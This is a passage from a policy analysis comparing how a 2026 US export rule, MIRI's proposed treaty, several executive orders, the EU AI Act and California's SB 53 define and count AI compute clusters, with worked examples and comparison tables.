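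BIS wrote that it wanted to control computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) The largest training runs use far more than 758 H100s. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. But the cluster of 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 had only about 2.7 times the threshold, so a much higher threshold would not have covered a cluster like that one.

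The license requirement applies to the supply of chips. If a data center takes delivery first and finds Chinese customers later, BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, for which the data center's owner or operator may need a license. Data centers that provided this much computing power to such customers before the rule have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

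Below the threshold, renting out chips remains largely free of these controls. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the new rule considerably narrows BIS's old position that providing cloud computing is not an export.

Under another part of the rule, suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of how the buyer's data centers are connected. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert chips sent to these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file regular reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

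### When are two data centers linked?

Morrison Foerster says the network between data centers has to let them pool resources, distribute work and copy data "as a unified whole". The connection can be digital, so the sites don't have to be close to each other.

A test based on whether sites share work is harder to avoid than a speed threshold. Nvidia got around the 2022 limit on chip links by slowing the links down. But an operator that cuts the connection between two sites from 400 to 200 Gbit/s still has linked data centers if the sites keep sharing work. Low-communication training doesn't clearly avoid the test either, even over a 1 Gbit/s line, because two sites that train one model share a workload.

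A speed threshold would also work badly for this rule because BIS wants to control running finished models as well as training them. A copy of a model often fits in one server or rack. Ten sites can each run copies while a program sends each user's request to the least busy site. A request is usually a few kilobytes of text, so even with slow links the customer gets a single service with the capacity of all ten sites. BIS's 2024 definition would have treated these sites as separate clusters if their links ran at 300 Gbit/s or less.

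Some linked sites are easy to classify as one cluster. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a product that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart and presents them to customers as one logical cluster. The product uses 12 strands of leased dark fiber, which could carry about 307,000 Gbit/s with the equipment in Epoch AI's study of linked sites, so a test based on networking speed would probably also count the two sites as one cluster. An operator abroad that sold its linked sites as a single system in this way could hardly argue that they were separate.

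Ordinary cloud services are harder to classify. Suppose two data centers replicate each other's data for backup but don't balance computing workloads between them. If sites must do everything in Morrison Foerster's summary to be linked, these two don't qualify, and an operator might keep other sites from counting as linked by switching off one function. If backups are enough, most of a large cloud company's data centers around the world could count as linked. The phrase "unified whole" suggests a closer connection than a shared backup service, but it doesn't specify anything an engineer could measure.

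A customer might also do the linking. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated providers and uses low-communication training to train one model on all 1,400. Each provider is below the threshold, and the only connection between them is the public internet. The customer's software probably doesn't make the two companies' data centers count as linked. The providers also may not know about the joint training. Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a provider can't ignore clear signs of joint training, but it doesn't have knowledge if it has seen no signs.

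A customer could run finished models in several providers' data centers without connecting them. Ten unrelated data centers with 700 H100s each could serve about as many users as one data center with 7,000. To cover this case, a rule would have to add up computing power by customer, but the linked-data-centers test adds it up by facility.

### Adding up several sites

An operator with several sites must decide which sites to combine and whose chips to count. BIS's preamble refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at one data center, their total is above the threshold but neither company's share is. The cautious approach is to count all such customers' chips together.

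The operator also has to consider time, because TPP measures computing capacity, not how long a customer uses it. This leads to a strange result for a rule meant to limit the training of advanced models. A customer that rents 800 H100s for two days is above 12,000,000 TPP, while one that rents 700 for a year is below it, even though the second customer gets about 160 times as much computing.

Suppose an operator in Japan has five data centers, and some of the H100s at each serve companies based in China: 300 each at A, B and C, 500 at D, and 600 at E. A, B and C form an ordinary cloud region that moves customers' jobs between buildings. D and E are in other cities and store backups for each other.

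| Sites that count as linked | H100s serving Chinese companies | TPP, in millions | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 to 600 per site | 4.7 to 9.5 | No |
| A, B and C | 900 | 14.2 | Yes |
| D and E | 1,100 | 17.4 | Yes |
| All five | 2,200 | 34.8 | Yes |

The operator should probably treat A, B and C as linked. Whether D and E are also linked depends on whether sharing backups is enough. The operator could avoid this question by applying for a license for all five, but BIS might refuse it.

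Morrison Foerster suggests that operators check whether their sites might count together, and consider separating the computing for covered customers from the rest. Here, the operator could move the Chinese customers out of C, which would leave A and B with 600 H100s between them. The advice is reasonable, but operators could also use it to get around the rule's purpose. An operator with enough unconnected sites could provide almost 12,000,000 TPP at each. The customers would find it harder to train one large model on these chips but could still run many copies of a smaller one.

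Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise in comments. BIS accepts comments until January 19, 2027. The firm also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data center projects "contestable". Because BIS issued an interim final rule, suppliers and data centers must comply while this debate continues.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The change of authors might explain why the rule's definition differs so much from the one in BIS's 2024 proposal. But BIS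 had already removed link speed from its chip controls in 2023, so its own staff might also have left it out of the definition.

### Sixteen H100s and the word "or"

MIRI's proposed treaty has the much more ambitious goal of preventing anyone from creating artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If a developer exceeded the treaty's limits without permission from a new international agency, the treaty's parties would have to assume that the developer was trying to build such a system.

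The treaty's hardware term is "covered chip cluster". It means chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- they are in the same place
- the bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s
- they are "networked to perform workloads together"

Biden's 2023 order joined its conditions with "and", so owners could stay outside the definition by not meeting any one of them. MIRI's definition uses "or", so meeting one condition is enough to be covered. The table shows how MIRI's definition would apply to three servers with eight H100s each.

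| Three H100 servers | Same place? | Over 25 Gbit/s in total? | Networked to work together? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one room, with no network | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| In three cities, with 100 Gbit/s links but separate jobs | No | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| In three cities, with 1 Gbit/s links, training one model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| In three cities, with 1 Gbit/s links and separate jobs | No | No | No | No |

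Each condition covers a case that the others could miss. The same-room condition counts servers even before anyone has installed the cables, which makes sense because an owner can connect them very quickly. Inspectors can confirm that the servers are there without reading network records. The bandwidth condition covers distant machines that could work together but may not be doing so yet, and inspectors can check it from the equipment. The joint-workload condition covers low-communication training over links too slow for the bandwidth condition, but a regulator needs evidence of how the owner set up or used the machines.

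The drawback of the treaty's definition is that it is very broad. Its threshold is about 47 times lower than the one in the export rule. Two Rubin chips, which together equal 17.7 H100s, exceed it. The treaty's own examples of covered clusters include a single rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, three H100 servers in one building, and every supercomputer. Many university laboratories would have a covered cluster, and so would companies that only run a chatbot for their own staff.

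Defining clusters by co-location causes a problem when several companies share a building. If 20 tenants of a commercial data center each have one server with eight H100s, no tenant exceeds the threshold, but the building contains 160 H100s. The definition doesn't mention owners, so it is unclear whether the servers together count as a covered cluster and, if so, who is responsible for it.

Adding up bandwidth also makes the second condition easier to meet as the number of servers grows. Suppose 30 offices in different towns each have one server and an ordinary 1 Gbit/s internet connection. If each connection counts once, the total is 30 Gbit/s, and the 30 servers could be a covered cluster even though each connection is slow. Setting the bandwidth threshold per server or per chip would avoid this.

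The definition's opening words, "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", are also loose, because they could mean that a set of chips needs no connection at all. Two Rubin chips in different countries would then be a covered cluster. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because their example of three servers specifies that the servers are in the same building, which would be unnecessary if any set of chips counted.

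A threshold this low would make little sense in a reporting rule like BIS's, which was supposed to affect no more than 15 companies. It fits a ban better, because one hidden training run could defeat the treaty's purpose. Sixteen H100s running at 40% utilization can perform about 2×10^23 operations in a year, less than half of what Covenant-72B's training took. A developer would need about 500 clusters at the limit to perform 10^26 operations in a year. It also couldn't train one model on all of them, because using them together would make them a single covered cluster.

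MIRI's treaty also allows its limits to change over time, which matters because smaller and smaller machines will reach a fixed capacity threshold as chips get faster. If a single chip exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, the conditions on location and networking will no longer exclude any machine built with it.

### Rules that count training operations

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 avoid these boundary problems by regulating developers of large models. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

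Neither threshold depends on where the training takes place, so 10^26 operations count the same whether a developer performs them in one building or across 23 sites. SB 53 also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving these stages to another cluster.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 omits the earlier bill's duties for cluster operators. This makes it simpler, but it doesn't require a cloud company that trains no large models itself to check whether its customers do.

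A data center that rents 758 H100s to a Chinese company is above the export rule's threshold from the first day, but the company would have to train a model on all of them for almost 13 months to reach the AI Act's threshold. An export control has to apply this early because it is meant to deny access before the customer has trained the model.

### A data center that can match the state of the art

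President Biden issued Executive Order 14141 six days before he left office. It defined a "frontier AI data center" by the models a developer could build there. The center had to be capable of producing, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art in performance or training compute (*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Federal Register, 2025).

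This definition needs no updating, because the required capacity rises with the size of the leading models. But it doesn't give an owner a definite number. Grok 4's training took about 5×10^26 operations. At 40% utilization, a data center would need about 146,000 H100s to do this in 100 days, or about 40,000 to do it in a year. Whether a site with 60,000 H100s qualifies therefore depends on what counts as a reasonable time. If the standard is performance rather than the number of operations, a skilled developer might need even fewer chips.

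The vagueness caused little trouble because owners didn't have to apply the definition to themselves. Biden's order told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land where companies could build such data centers. The departments could choose sites with plenty of space and power. A company that risked a penalty for failing to report would have needed a clearer definition.

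The order also defined a data center as a facility in a fixed location, made up of "one or more permanent or semi-permanent structures" or a dedicated space inside one. A campus with eight buildings could therefore be a single data center. This definition would have helped in the 2023 order, which relied on the term "single datacenter" without defining it. Two distant sites that could match the state of the art only by working together would probably not have qualified.

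President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 with Executive Order 14318, which speeds up permits for data centers. The new order defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. Power is a practical measure for permitting because developers have to agree on it with the electricity supplier anyway. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 100 megawatts can power at most 80,000 H100s, and fewer once cooling is included.

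### Two sites with 500 H100s each

A small example shows how the hardware tests differ. Two data centers in Japan, each with 500 H100s in one hall, are 50 kilometers apart and connected by a 100 Gbit/s line. Their operator moves jobs between the sites and keeps the same data at both, and all the chips serve a company based in China. The case also meets the export rule's other conditions.

Each site has 7.9 million TPP, which is below the export rule's threshold, but together they have 15.8 million. A supplier that knows about the arrangement needs a license to ship the chips. If the operator ran the sites separately, the supplier would not need one under section 744.24.

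Under MIRI's treaty, each site has about 31 times the computing capacity needed to count as a covered cluster, with or without the line between them. Together, the two sites have only about 1% of the 16-bit capacity required by the 2023 and 2024 US definitions. They also fall short of the export regulations' definition of a supercomputer, with 67 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic instead of the required 100. At this size, only the result under the export rule depends on whether the sites are linked.

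If the Chinese company trains one model on all 1,000 chips at 40% utilization, the training run reaches 10^25 operations after about 292 days and 10^26 after eight years. The AI Act could then apply to the model if the company offered it in the EU, wherever the chips were.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Role of location | Role of networking | Capacity threshold, in H100-equivalents | Two linked sites with 500 H100s each |
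|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | Must be one data center | Must exceed 100 Gbit/s | About 101,000 in 16-bit arithmetic | Not covered |
| BIS cluster proposal (2024) | Apparently never finalized | None | Must exceed 300 Gbit/s | About 101,000 in 16-bit arithmetic | Not covered |
| US supercomputer definition | In force as of August 2026 | Must fit in 41,600 cubic feet | Must operate as one system, with no minimum speed | About 1,500 H100s in 64-bit arithmetic | Not covered |
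| US export rule, section 744.24 | In force since November 19, 2026 | One data center, or several if linked | Links sites that operate as one | About 758, serving covered customers | Covered together, but not separately |
| MIRI's treaty (2025) | Proposal | Same place is enough | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, or joint work, is enough | 16 | Covered, even separately |
| Executive Order 14141 (2025) | Revoked July 2025 | One facility, possibly with several buildings | None stated | No number; must be able to match the state of the art | Not covered |
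| EU AI Act | In force | None | None | None; 10^25 training operations | Depends on the training run |
| California SB 53 | In force | None | None | None; 10^26 training operations | Depends on the training run |
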